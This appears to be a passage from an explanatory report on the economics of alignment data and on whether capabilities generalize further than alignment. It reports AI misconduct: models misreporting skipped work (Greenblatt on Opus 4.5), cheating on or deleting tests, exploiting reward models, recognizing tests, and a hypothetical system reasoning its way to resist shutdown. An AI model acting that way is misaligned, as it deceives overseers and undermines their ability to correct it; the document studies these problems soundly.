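**Subsidies** are most useful when a safety method helps many companies. In the earlier example, a grant of just over $10 million would persuade one company to develop a method worth $100 million to all five. Tsoy finds that a subsidy should go to the firms that use AI if they already do some safety training themselves, and otherwise to the provider. But a company can use a grant to replace its own safety spending and spend the savings on speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources make a crowded race more dangerous, so a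 government might also have to limit the number of competitors. They also find that a cautious public AGI project can sometimes help.

Each of these remedies works better if it applies to all competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals may slow down, speed up or do nothing, depending on the size of the prize and the number of rivals. Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

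In Gan's model, publishing every capabilities discovery immediately would have the same effect as a common rule, since no company could then get ahead. Real companies would publish late or withhold some results, and foreign rivals could read what was published. A binding limit on every company's speed would avoid those problems if governments could enforce it, and companies might welcome it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in UChicago News that this is one reason AI executives call for regulation while spending billions of dollars on the race.

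## Is data about the world cheaper than data about human preferences?

Data about the world is far cheaper per token than data about human preferences. Filtering a million tokens of web text costs roughly 3 cents, while paying people to compare a million tokens of AI answers costs about $7,200. But a developer needs millions of times as much text as comparisons, so preparing the text for a large model can cost more in total.

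The price gap per token has also narrowed. Preference data has become cheaper because AI models now do much of the judging, for a cent or two per comparison. Data about the world has become more expensive, with companies paying hundreds or thousands of dollars for a single new training task in programming or office work.

### Web text

DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The text included web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is a common source of such text and contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, by Epoch AI's count.

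Developers have gathered most of their web text for almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, say they know of no payments to the people who wrote it. Developers do have to pay for filtering, which they need because most web pages are poor training material. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, turned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into 15 trillion tokens of usable text. They used more than 120,000 chip-hours to train small models on differently filtered samples and find out which filters worked best. At $4 an hour, that is about $480,000, or 3 cents per million tokens, not counting salaries and the ordinary computing needed to process the pages. Some stricter filters remove 90 percent of the data (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-CC*), which would raise the cost of the remaining text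 tenfold, to about 32 cents per million tokens.

Owners of text have started to charge for it. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If each book had 70,000 words, the price was about $32,000 per million tokens, more than four times what human-judged answers cost. The settlement was for illegal copying, so it isn't a market price. Those books would make up only about 0.14 percent of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, so at similar prices even a small part of a developer's text would cost billions of dollars.

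Free text is also limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projected that models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

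The date depends mostly on how fast training sets grow. Epoch AI measured growth of 3.7-fold a year, which would take a developer from 33 trillion tokens in mid-2026 to 300 trillion by early 2028. Recent growth looks slower. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so DeepSeek's 33 trillion two years later is only a little more than double. If training sets keep doubling every two years, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2032. But comparing two companies is a crude way to measure a trend, and the developers of the strongest models don't publish their figures.

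Developers who run short of text can train on the same text repeatedly, which uses more computing power for less benefit. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained models on copies of the text with random words hidden. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

### Human judgments

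Estimates of the price of one human comparison range from 10 cents to more than a dollar. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a reward model built from human and AI judgments, gives 10 to 70 cents for comparisons that took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites 50 cents to $1 per human-labeled example. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per example, based on the $60,000 or more that crowdworkers received for an earlier dataset. Simpler judgments are cheaper. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid people about 8 cents to label a TikTok comment for hate speech.

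Specialists cost more per hour and often need more time. The median advertised rate for AI training work was $50 an hour in December 2026 (AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). For law, medicine and finance, the median is $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another, even among jobs open to US residents (AITraining.jobs, *The AI Training Rate Card*). A few experts earn $1,000 an hour (Advisor Perspectives, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026).

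The median advertised rate for US residents was $90 an hour for both safety work, such as trying to provoke harmful answers, and work in mathematics and science. So an hour of work on safety data costs about as much as an hour on capabilities data. At that rate, a five-minute judgment costs $7.50.

Judges also disagree often, which makes reliable comparisons more expensive. Bai and colleagues reported 63 percent agreement on the comparisons for Anthropic's early assistants, where random guessing would give 50 percent. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that when two of its authors judged the same 50 pairs of answers per task, they agreed on 80 percent of the pairs for helpfulness but only 60 percent for summaries.

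Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each judge picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 63 percent implies that q, the accuracy of a single judge, is about 0.75. Taking the majority vote of three judges raises accuracy to about 85 percent, and five judges raise it to about 90 percent. At $1.30 a judgment, a comparison costs $3.90 with three judges and $6.50 with five. But some disagreement comes from differences in taste. In those cases neither answer is better, and more judges only show which one is more popular.

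### The price of a million tokens

Banerjee and colleagues list the sizes of several public comparison sets. The last two columns apply their estimate of $1.30 per comparison.

| Comparison set | Comparisons | Average tokens in each | Cost of the whole set | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic HH (helpful and harmless answers) | 45,000 | 180 | $58,500 | $7,200 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 93,000 | 356 | $120,900 | $3,700 |
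| HelpSteer3 (assistant answers) | 18,000 | 1,052 | $23,400 | $1,200 |

Web text costs 3 cents per million tokens, and the Anthropic comparisons cost more than 200,000 times as much. The other two sets look cheaper than the Anthropic comparisons partly because the table uses the same price for every comparison, even though longer answers take more time to read.

Facts about the world aren't inherently cheaper to write down than preferences. Web text is cheaper mostly because people had already written it for other reasons. Kandpal and Raffel estimate what it would cost to commission the text. They assume that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage in 167 countries. A million words would then cost about $2,100, or $1,600 per million tokens, which is more than the HelpSteer3 comparisons cost. Writing that takes thought costs much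 more. One edition of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* cost $32 million for about 40 million words, or roughly $600,000 per million tokens.

Cost per token is also a misleading measure because the two kinds of data teach a model different things. Pretraining has to teach it grammar, facts and programming from scratch. By the time developers train on human comparisons, the model can already produce both good and bad answers, and training only has to make the good ones more likely. A comparison between two answers contains at most one bit of information, but that bit is about the behavior the developer wants to change. A page about the history of Portugal contains far more information, but almost none of it is about how an assistant should behave.

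As a result, developers need far fewer comparisons. OpenAI trained InstructGPT using rankings for only about 33,000 prompts. The Anthropic set in the table contains about 8 million tokens, and DeepSeek's pretraining text is about 4 million times as large. Filtering 33 trillion tokens at 3 cents per million would cost about $1 million, or 18 times as much as buying all 45,000 comparisons.

Training on the text costs far more than filtering it. Xu and colleagues give the usual approximation for the number of operations:

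6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. DeepSeek's larger model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $4 an hour, the training costs about $27 million. DeepSeek may have paid less, but collecting the text is still a small part of the cost of learning from it.

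### AI judges, written principles and synthetic documents

Developers can reduce the cost of preference data by having an AI model make the comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues used a small model to write conversations with two possible endings. A larger model then compared each pair of endings 32 times, in random order, and the majority decided. This cost about 1 cent per pair for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. Nearly all the money went to the repeated judging, so a single vote on each pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent.

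They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human or AI comparisons. At every budget from $100 to $1,000, the AI comparisons worked at least as well as the human ones. Human comparisons became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where they beat the best AI set for two of the three models. They never caught up on summaries. Another AI model judged these results, and its judging may have favored models trained on AI comparisons. The benefit of AI comparisons leveled off after a few hundred dollars, and buying more made some models worse.

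People still have to write an AI judge's instructions, decide what counts as a good answer, and check at least a sample of the judgments. The Skywork developers used more human work than that. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs over about nine months, and an automatic process selected tens of millions more. The human work covered only a couple of percent of the data but accounted for most of the improvement. At 10 to 70 cents a pair, it would have cost at most $350,000.

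Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many individual human judgments with a short list of written principles. A model answers harmful requests, criticizes its answers according to a principle, and rewrites them, and developers then train it on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and these comparisons train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic generated about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons this way. At $1.30 each, that many human comparisons would have cost about $238,000. Anthropic still used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. People also had to write the principles, and a vague or mistaken principle can affect every comparison that relies on it.

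DeepSeek has gone further in replacing human comparisons. For tasks that a program can't easily check, it gives the model written scoring guides, called rubrics, and trains it to judge answers as well as produce them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the human annotation this requires as minimal, but gives no number or price.

Synthetic documents provide alignment data as ordinary text, which is a cheaper format. A developer describes how an AI system should behave and has a model write stories, articles and discussions that show this behavior. If these documents made up 1 percent of the pretraining data, the share that Tice and colleagues used, a dataset of 33 trillion tokens would include 330 billion tokens of them. At 59 cents per million tokens, the July 2026 price that Banerjee and colleagues used, a model with 32 billion parameters could write them for about $195,000. A stronger model would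 cost more. People still have to decide what good behavior is and check that the documents don't all repeat the same few situations.

### Rising costs for capabilities

Capabilities data has become more expensive as developers try to teach models skills they don't learn well from web text. The quality of a financial analysis can't be tested objectively, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work looks like, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The article follows a laid-off marketing writer who was paid to invent questions, write ideal answers and list the criteria that made them ideal. Each task took several hours.

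These criteria record what people judge to be better, so they are much like preference data, but companies buy them to make models more capable. The argument that capabilities research has a cost advantage because it uses general data therefore doesn't apply to them.

Companies also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practice. Each task in an environment includes an instruction and a way to score the result. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry, found that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of the simpler website copies, according to SemiAnalysis. Exclusive use of an environment costs four or five times as much.

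At these prices, 10,000 tasks cost between $2 million and $20 million. The same money would buy 1.5 million to 15 million human comparisons at $1.30 each. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Barber and Denain point out that even this is small compared with what leading companies spend on computing power.

Tasks can be much cheaper when software generates them, as with the Qwen Team's planted bugs. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that generated tasks tend to be less varied and less informative, and predicts that developers will prefer fewer, more expensive ones. Mechanize sells such expensive tasks, so it has a commercial interest in that prediction. But its reasoning is plausible if, as it estimates, a model uses about $2,400 of computing power on each task in training, because developers gain little by saving $1,000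 on a task that wastes the $2,400.

Longer tasks cost more to check. If nobody has completed a task, a developer can't tell whether it is difficult or impossible, so a second expert may have to attempt it without seeing the answer. At $90 an hour, one attempt at an eight-hour task costs $720. The developer also has to find ways a model could get a high score without doing the work, which takes many rounds of revision. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that managing contractors and checking their work was harder than finding experts.

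### Why a program can check code but not intentions

Training models on mathematics and code is cheap because one check can score any number of attempts. A programmer writes a set of tests once, and a computer can run them on thousands of attempted fixes for almost nothing. A mathematics problem needs only a known answer. When a person compares two answers, the judgment covers only those two, so scoring any others takes a reward model, which can be wrong.

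Reusing a check matters because reinforcement learning needs many attempts at the same task. The model learns from the difference between success and failure, so it learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Developers often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A $1,000 task attempted 128 times costs about $8 per attempt, and less if the developer reuses it for the next model. Paying an expert $90 to spend an hour checking each attempt would cost $11,520, and the developer would have to pay again for the next model.

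A program can check some alignment behavior in the same way, such as whether an answer stays within a word limit or whether a model ran the tests it reported running. But it can't check whether the model was trying to do what the user wanted. If one model fixes a bug because it is trying to help, and another writes the identical fix only because it expects someone to check its work, any test of the code will give both the same score.

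A developer could try to tell them apart by creating a situation in which the second model believes nobody will check. But the developer would have to think of that situation in advance, the model might recognize it as a test, and other situations would remain untested even if the model behaved well in this one. A mathematics answer is different because the developer only needs to know whether that answer is correct, not what the model would do on another problem.

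Models can also cheat on tests of code, as the Qwen Team's model did. The people Barber and Denain interviewed considered resistance to cheating the most important quality in a training environment. Developers can usually add a check for a particular trick once they know about it, but nobody knows how to write a general check for good intentions.

### Cheap judgments can be wrong

Cheap preference data doesn't help if the judgments don't measure what the developer wants. One dataset that Banerjee and colleagues tested contains 385,000 comparisons of Reddit comments. It treats a comment as better than an earlier one if the later comment got a higher score. The comparisons cost almost nothing because Reddit users had already voted for their own reasons. But all three models trained on them became less helpful. Reddit users also vote for jokes and for comments they happen to see, and a popular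 comment can be a poor model for an assistant's answer.

AI judges can be consistently wrong. The judge that labeled the helpfulness data agreed with its own majority verdict 92 percent of the time, so repeated votes mostly matched the first one. If a judge rates long answers higher regardless of quality, asking it 32 times won't correct that. Two AI judges from different companies may also share a bias if they were trained on similar text.

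People have the same problem when they can't evaluate the work. Suppose a model writes two versions of a program, and one has a hidden security flaw but a more confident explanation. Crowdworkers who can't read the code may judge by the explanation. If each has only a 40 percent chance of picking the safer program, a majority of three picks it 35 percent of the time, and a majority of five only 32 percent. Paying for more judges makes the label less likely to be right, even though the judges agree with each other more often than they would by guessing.

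A security engineer might find a flaw in a program in an hour for $90. That is 69 times the price of a crowdworker's comparison, but it could still be worth the money. The harder case is a program so complex that no engineer can evaluate it in a reasonable time. More money can't solve this directly, because there is no qualified judge to hire. Developers would need tools or AI assistants that help people find flaws, and would have to know that those assistants were reliable.

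### When the claim holds

The claim that data about the world is cheaper than data about human preferences was most accurate around 2020 to 2022, when developers could take web text freely and relied on people for nearly all comparisons of model answers. It weakened for ordinary requests once AI models could judge answers about as well as crowdworkers. It has weakened further since about 2025, as companies have spent heavily on expert-written tasks and training environments. When developers buy new data today, an hour of an expert's time costs about the same whether it is for capabilities or alignment.

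General data is still much cheaper than judgments that take an expert hours to make. Capabilities research has another advantage when a program can check the result, because tests for code don't get more expensive when a model makes more attempts. If public text runs out, or courts and publishers make developers pay for more of it, the price advantage of general data will shrink further.

Even in its strongest form, the claim explains little of the gap in spending. Ten million human comparisons at $1.30 each would cost $13 million, about 0.13 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company with that budget can afford all the ordinary preference data it can use. Such companies are short of reliable judgments of difficult work and of behavior nobody has thought to test.

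## Does the world correct false beliefs but not bad values?

The world corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad values. An AI system with a false belief makes predictions that fail, and those failures can correct the belief without anyone's help. A system with a bad goal may predict everything correctly, in which case no failed prediction would correct the goal. General data would therefore improve capabilities more than alignment even if preference data were free. Developers can still make progress on alignment because text contains a great deal of information about human values, and they can train away bad behavior that they can see.

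Researchers usually treat this as a question about generalization, or how far behavior learned in training carries over to new situations. Some say capabilities generalize further than alignment, and others say the reverse. They often mean different things by "further", so some of their arguments don't conflict.

### How the world corrects mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the best-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. When a system has a wrong belief, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions".

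Suppose a language model has learned that water boils at 50°C. When it reads a sentence that gives the right temperature, it assigns the correct next token a probability p of only 1 percent. Training penalizes it by an amount called the loss:

loss = −ln(p)

The loss is 4.6 when the model gives the correct number a probability of 1 percent and 0.1 when it gives it 90 percent, so training adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct number more likely. The same mistake raises the loss on recipes, chemistry textbooks and instructions for sterilizing bottles, even though nobody wrote them to teach an AI system anything.

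The world doesn't correct bad goals the way it corrects false beliefs. A coding model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is only to pass the tests can write the same code and earn the same reward. Yudkowsky argues that a goal can fit every training case and still lead to terrible behavior elsewhere, with no failed prediction to reveal the problem.

Yudkowsky also argues that general intelligence has a fairly simple core. The same methods of reasoning work in many subjects, which is how humans reached the Moon without having evolved to build rockets. He sees no comparably simple core that would make a system want what people want.

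Soares made a similar argument in 2022, comparing good reasoning to a well that many kinds of training pull a system into. Systems in the well reason in similar ways, but they can have almost any goal, and nothing equally strong pulls their goals toward the ones developers intended. Soares adds that better reasoning can undo alignment training. For example, developers might train a system to accept being switched off. Once it plans well enough, it could work out that staying on would help it achieve almost any goal, which gives it a reason to resist. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which capabilities leap ahead and alignment fails to keep up.

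A commenter in a later discussion gave a more general reason for the difference. Every observation comes from the same universe, so a system can learn arithmetic from thousands of sources that aren't about arithmetic. Even a false statement carries information, because something caused a person to make it. But human values depend on the particular history of one species, so a measurement of a distant star contains no information about them.

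A capable system can also correct its own mistakes after training ends. If a coding model has learned a wrong rule about date formats, its program will crash, and the model can trace the crash to that rule. It has a reason to do this whatever its goal is. If the model has also learned to value flattering users as well as helping them, no crash will reveal that as a mistake. The model may notice the habit, but whether it tries to stop depends on the goals it already has.

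### The argument in steps

The argument can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Facts about the world are connected, so a false belief or a bad method of reasoning causes failures in many places, and any of those failures can help to correct it.
2. Many different goals produce the same behavior in training, so training can't tell them apart.
3. Outside training, nothing except people pushes a system's goals toward what people intended.
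4. As systems become more capable, they face more situations that training didn't cover and that people can't supervise.
5. Therefore, capabilities will keep working in situations where alignment fails.

Even if all four premises are true, a system might still learn the intended goal, or one close enough to it. The conclusion holds only if this is unlikely, which depends on how closely the system's values are connected. Suppose there are 20 kinds of moral choice with two options each, and training covers 12 of them. If the choices were unrelated, 2⁸, or 256, patterns of behavior in the other eight would fit the training. But a person who objects to lying to a friend will probably also object to lying to a doctor. If a model's values are connected in the same way, far fewer than 256 patterns are likely.

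Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as their main evidence. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, partly by giving them a desire for sex. People later invented contraception, which let them satisfy that desire without having children. Their ability to solve problems carried over to the modern world, but their desires became less closely tied to reproduction.

Quintin Pope replies in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that humanity's sudden gain in ability happened for reasons specific to evolution. As Steven Byrnes (2025) summarizes the argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, early humans began to pass on far more of what they learned than other animals could, while language models already learn from the knowledge humans have accumulated. Other critics point out that people still have children and haven't died out, so evolution didn't fail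 completely.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and suggests a different comparison. He imagines a designer who built human brains 100,000 years ago, gave them drives that led to many descendants in the Africa of that time, and then left. The designer returns today to find people eating ice cream, playing video games and taking hormonal birth control. People have created choices that the designer never tested. They can still learn which ideas are true through experiments and logic, but nothing shows them which desires the designer intended.

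The AI developers in this comparison don't have to leave for 100,000 years. If people review each discovery an AI system makes, they can tell the system what they want in light of it. Byrnes thinks this will stop working once AI systems can, by themselves and for long periods, produce ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, although people may still check much of that work.

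The claim that capabilities share a simple core may be too strong. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, lc notes that companies spend billions of dollars on training environments for particular skills, and that models improve much faster at the skills they practice than at others. If reasoning carried over freely, companies could train models on cheap mathematics problems and get models that are good at law. One commenter replied that each new generation of models has still improved at many tasks at once, and that training on a single subject eventually stops working. Together, these observations suggest that capabilities do generalize, but that developers have to pay for much of the improvement.

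The argument is also hard to test. As lc complains, it depends on vague words such as "powerful", so it doesn't predict when alignment should start to fail. Soares says that good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, and admits that people who doubt the argument now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. Soares may be right, but then the good behavior of current models can neither refute the argument nor support it.

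### Millidge's five arguments for alignment

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. The idea came from a remark in a paper on RLHF that a reward model usually generalizes better than the policy, the model that learns from its scores. If judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, a system's ability to tell good outcomes from bad should stay ahead of its power to act. Millidge gives five reasons to expect this:

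1. Reward models are small and easy to train compared with the models that do the work. They function well even though developers have never put much effort into them.
2. Caution is a good response to uncertainty about values. A system that doesn't know whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to handle, because the system has to explore.
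3. Judging is easier than producing. Checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one, and most people can recognize a good outcome that they couldn't bring about.
4. Most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it. Few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
5. Young children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

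Millidge adds that models learn about values almost for free, because people write about them so much.

The first of these arguments is strongest for reward models that consist of a language model with one extra layer, which computes

r = w · h + b

Here h is a list of numbers the language model computes from an answer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If h contains 8,192 numbers, the layer has only 8,193 parameters, while the model underneath may have tens of billions. So few parameters can be enough only because the larger model already computes most of what the score depends on. This supports Millidge's view that judgment becomes easy once a model is capable, but it doesn't show that the scores are right for unfamiliar answers. Developers also often retrain the larger model, and the Skywork team's nine months of human checking suggest that a good reward model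 can take a lot of work.

Caution works only if a system can detect when its estimates are unreliable. Suppose it rates plan A at 8, give or take 1, and plan B at 10, give or take 4. If it subtracts the uncertainty from each rating, it gets 7 for A and 6 for B, so it chooses A. But if plan C would be a disaster and the system mistakenly rates it at 10, give or take 1, C gets 9 and the system chooses it. A cautious system can also do harm by refusing to act, for example when someone needs urgent medical advice.

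The comparisons with people are weaker evidence. A two-year-old may know that it wants a whole bag of sweets, but its parents want something else. Alignment means getting one agent to want what another intends, and knowing one's own desires doesn't achieve that. Children come to share many of their parents' values, but that takes years, and they start with human instincts that an AI system may not have.

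People also do things they judge to be bad. Byrnes lists social media and fentanyl among the inventions that satisfy human drives more directly than anything available to our ancestors. Someone with an addiction may understand that it is ruining their life and still be unable to stop.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

AI models can also describe good behavior without following their own advice. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ChatGPT has said that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and has then encouraged them. They argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept determining what it does.

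Ryan Greenblatt describes a more ordinary example in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to reproduce the results of a research paper and test some further ideas, telling it to be thorough. The model often skipped large parts of the project without mentioning this in its report. When Greenblatt asks models directly whether they followed all the instructions, they typically answer right away that they didn't.

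The models evidently had access to the truth about their work, but Greenblatt isn't sure whether they had it in mind when they wrote their reports. Their behavior looks more like a set of habits that make work appear successful than like deliberate lying. Greenblatt thinks the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to check, where a model can earn a higher reward by skipping a difficult part than by trying it and visibly failing.

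This is mostly one researcher's experience with two models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the newer one was better. Greenblatt gives models unusually long and difficult projects, and he expects the problem to be much less common in everyday programming. Still, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a model that understands honesty well will report its own work honestly.

Millidge accepts part of this objection. In the 2024 essay, Millidge writes that developers still have to decide which values to give an AI system, and acknowledges not fully understanding how to instill them. The five arguments are therefore much better evidence that AI systems will understand human values than that they will act on them.

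### When judging is easier than producing

Judging work is easier than producing it when the judge can see everything that matters. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication, but finding 89 by dividing 8,633 by each prime in turn takes 24 divisions.

Some judgments about values are like this. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which people can oppose without knowing how to make one. An AI system that shared their opposition could apply it to methods of making a plague that nobody has invented yet. In that case, alignment would extend further than capabilities, because the system would have the right attitude toward things it couldn't do.

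But the judge usually sees a plan, not its outcome, and so must predict what the plan will cause before deciding whether that would be good. For example, a judge can't tell from an order for laboratory supplies whether the buyer wants to make a vaccine or start a plague. Predicting the outcome requires knowledge and reasoning, so a judge who is much less capable than the planner may approve a terrible plan despite having good values.

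*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that people can still judge current models' work by reading it, although they sometimes need AI help with long records. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were less reliable. Misleading reports sometimes convinced them that a model had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Attempts that involved cheating accomplished less but looked better. Reviewers who examine the work itself may catch problems they would miss by trusting the report, but this takes much longer.

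Even a very accurate judge can fail when a system searches hard for a high score. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 exploits an error in the reward model and gets a higher score than any good answer. If a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a bad one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 0.1 percent for one answer, 63 percent for 1,000 answers and more than 99 percent for 5,000. Reinforcement learning works differently, but it also makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score well by mistake.

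Millidge concedes that a policy can find a reward model's errors if it optimizes directly for the scores, especially when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model. Developers can reduce this danger by penalizing the policy for moving too far from its original behavior. A stronger penalty makes the scores more trustworthy but limits how much the policy can improve.

### Does text about values constrain goals?

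People write constantly about human values, even though the laws of physics don't specify them. Court rulings, advice columns, novels and arguments between strangers show what people consider fair or cruel. A model that expects readers to admire a cruel act will predict their comments badly, which raises its loss just as a false belief about water's boiling point does. Training on text therefore corrects false beliefs about values. It also gives a language model a far more detailed description of those values than Byrnes's imaginary designer gave humans through crude drives.

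Yudkowsky's argument allows for this, because a belief about what people value is still a belief. The disagreement is about how hard it is to make a model act on that belief. Optimists expect this to be cheap, because a model that already understands human values doesn't have to learn them again. Suppose it could adopt any of a million goals, all equally likely. Picking out one of them takes

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits

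of information, and a comparison between two answers provides up to one bit. In the best case, 20 comparisons would be enough.

In practice, some goals are hard to tell apart because they lead to mostly the same choices. Suppose people compare 10,000 pairs of reports, each with one honest report and one that exaggerates. In 9,800 pairs they notice the exaggeration and prefer the honest report, but in the other 200 they are fooled and prefer the exaggerated one. The goal of being honest predicts 9,800 of their choices, while the goal of being convincing predicts all 10,000. More comparisons of the same kind would only add evidence for the wrong goal. Yudkowsky argues that this is a problem with human feedback in general, because the theory that best predicts people's ratings also predicts their mistakes.

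But training doesn't always produce the goal that fits the data best. A model rewarded for honesty in 98 percent of cases might be honest nearly everywhere and exaggerate in a few kinds of report. Similarly, people learn partly from pleasure, but most don't spend their lives pursuing its most direct source. Byrnes, for instance, has no desire to take cocaine. The example of the 10,000 reports shows that training can favor the wrong goal, but training won't necessarily produce that goal.

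Text may also connect one good behavior to others. A model that has read about many honest people has learned that they tend to be honest at work and at home, so training it to be honest in one setting may affect how it behaves elsewhere. The experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss on their website found such a connection for bad behavior: models trained to write insecure code also began to call themselves Nazis. Yudkowsky wrote, "I wouldn't have called this outcome", and said it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, in a comment that Clark (2025) quotes in *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!*

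That surprise is some evidence that Yudkowsky's original argument underestimated how much text constrains a model's behavior. On the website, Yudkowsky and Soares say the result makes them slightly more optimistic. But they doubt that what the model has learned to treat as "good" would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it as far as possible. For example, the model's idea of "good" might give too much weight to social approval and too little to uncomfortable truths.

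Text can also teach bad behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises the possibility that models trained on descriptions of AI systems escaping human control will behave that way themselves. To predict text well, a model must learn how both heroes and villains behave, so developers still need later training to determine which it will act like.

A commenter on lc's review points out that newer models are less likely than earlier ones to delete tests to make a program appear to pass, and takes this as evidence that training can make a model care about real success instead of its appearance. Another commenter answers that nobody knows whether current models care about real success or only its appearance, and that developers have no reliable way to choose which. The drop in deleted tests would fit either view, since a model that cared only about appearances would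 also stop deleting tests once developers began to check for it.

### Three meanings of "generalizes further"

Saying that one thing generalizes further than another can mean that it works in more situations, survives more training, or takes less work to obtain. One participant in the debate over Millidge's argument explicitly meant the last. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with what happens in new situations as a system keeps learning.

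| Meaning | Main argument for capabilities | Main argument for alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works in more situations | The same reasoning methods work in many subjects | People's values apply to outcomes that nobody can yet produce |
| Survives more training | Further experience corrects mistakes but not goals | A system with good goals has a reason to keep them |
| Takes less work to obtain | The world corrects many mistakes for free | Text already describes values, so training only has to connect them to behavior |

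The meanings need separating because a model can explain honesty well but still misreport its own work. Such a model understands honesty in a very wide range of situations, and could explain what a medieval merchant owed a customer or what a ship's captain should tell frightened passengers. Its programming skills also carry over to projects it has never seen. But it stops behaving honestly when the work is long and hard to check. Millidge is right about the model's understanding of values, but Yudkowsky is closer to the truth about its behavior.

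Suppose developers give this model more training on difficult programming projects, using graders who read only its reports. It becomes a better programmer, and it can still explain honesty, since nothing in the training penalizes a good explanation. But its reports become less honest because exaggeration earns a higher reward. If the graders compared every report with the work, the same amount of training could make the model more honest. How aligned the model remains therefore depends heavily on what the additional training rewards.

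Capabilities can also get worse with more training. Byrnes mentions reports that models trained to reason about science and mathematics became slightly worse at poetry. But a model has a reason to recover a skill it needs, whatever its goal is, while it has a reason to become honest again only if it already values honesty.

Teaching the model what honesty is took developers almost no extra work, because it learned this from text they were already using to teach it grammar and programming. Getting it to report honestly takes separate training, which is much harder when no program can check the reports.

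Greenblatt's forecasts from April 2026 reflect this difference. Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the misleading behavior would become much less common within a year on projects like the ones described, but thought similar behavior would very likely continue on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

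## How much alignment does training effort buy in experiments?

Small amounts of alignment training can greatly change a model's behavior. In one experiment from May 2026, training on about 30 books' worth of advice on ethical dilemmas cut harmful choices on a quite different test from 22 percent to about 1 percent. But in another experiment the gains mostly vanished after further training, and some low scores for harmful behavior came from models recognizing that they were being tested. The experiments also measure the effort needed to apply a method that works, which is far less than the effort needed to find one.

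### Advice about ethical dilemmas

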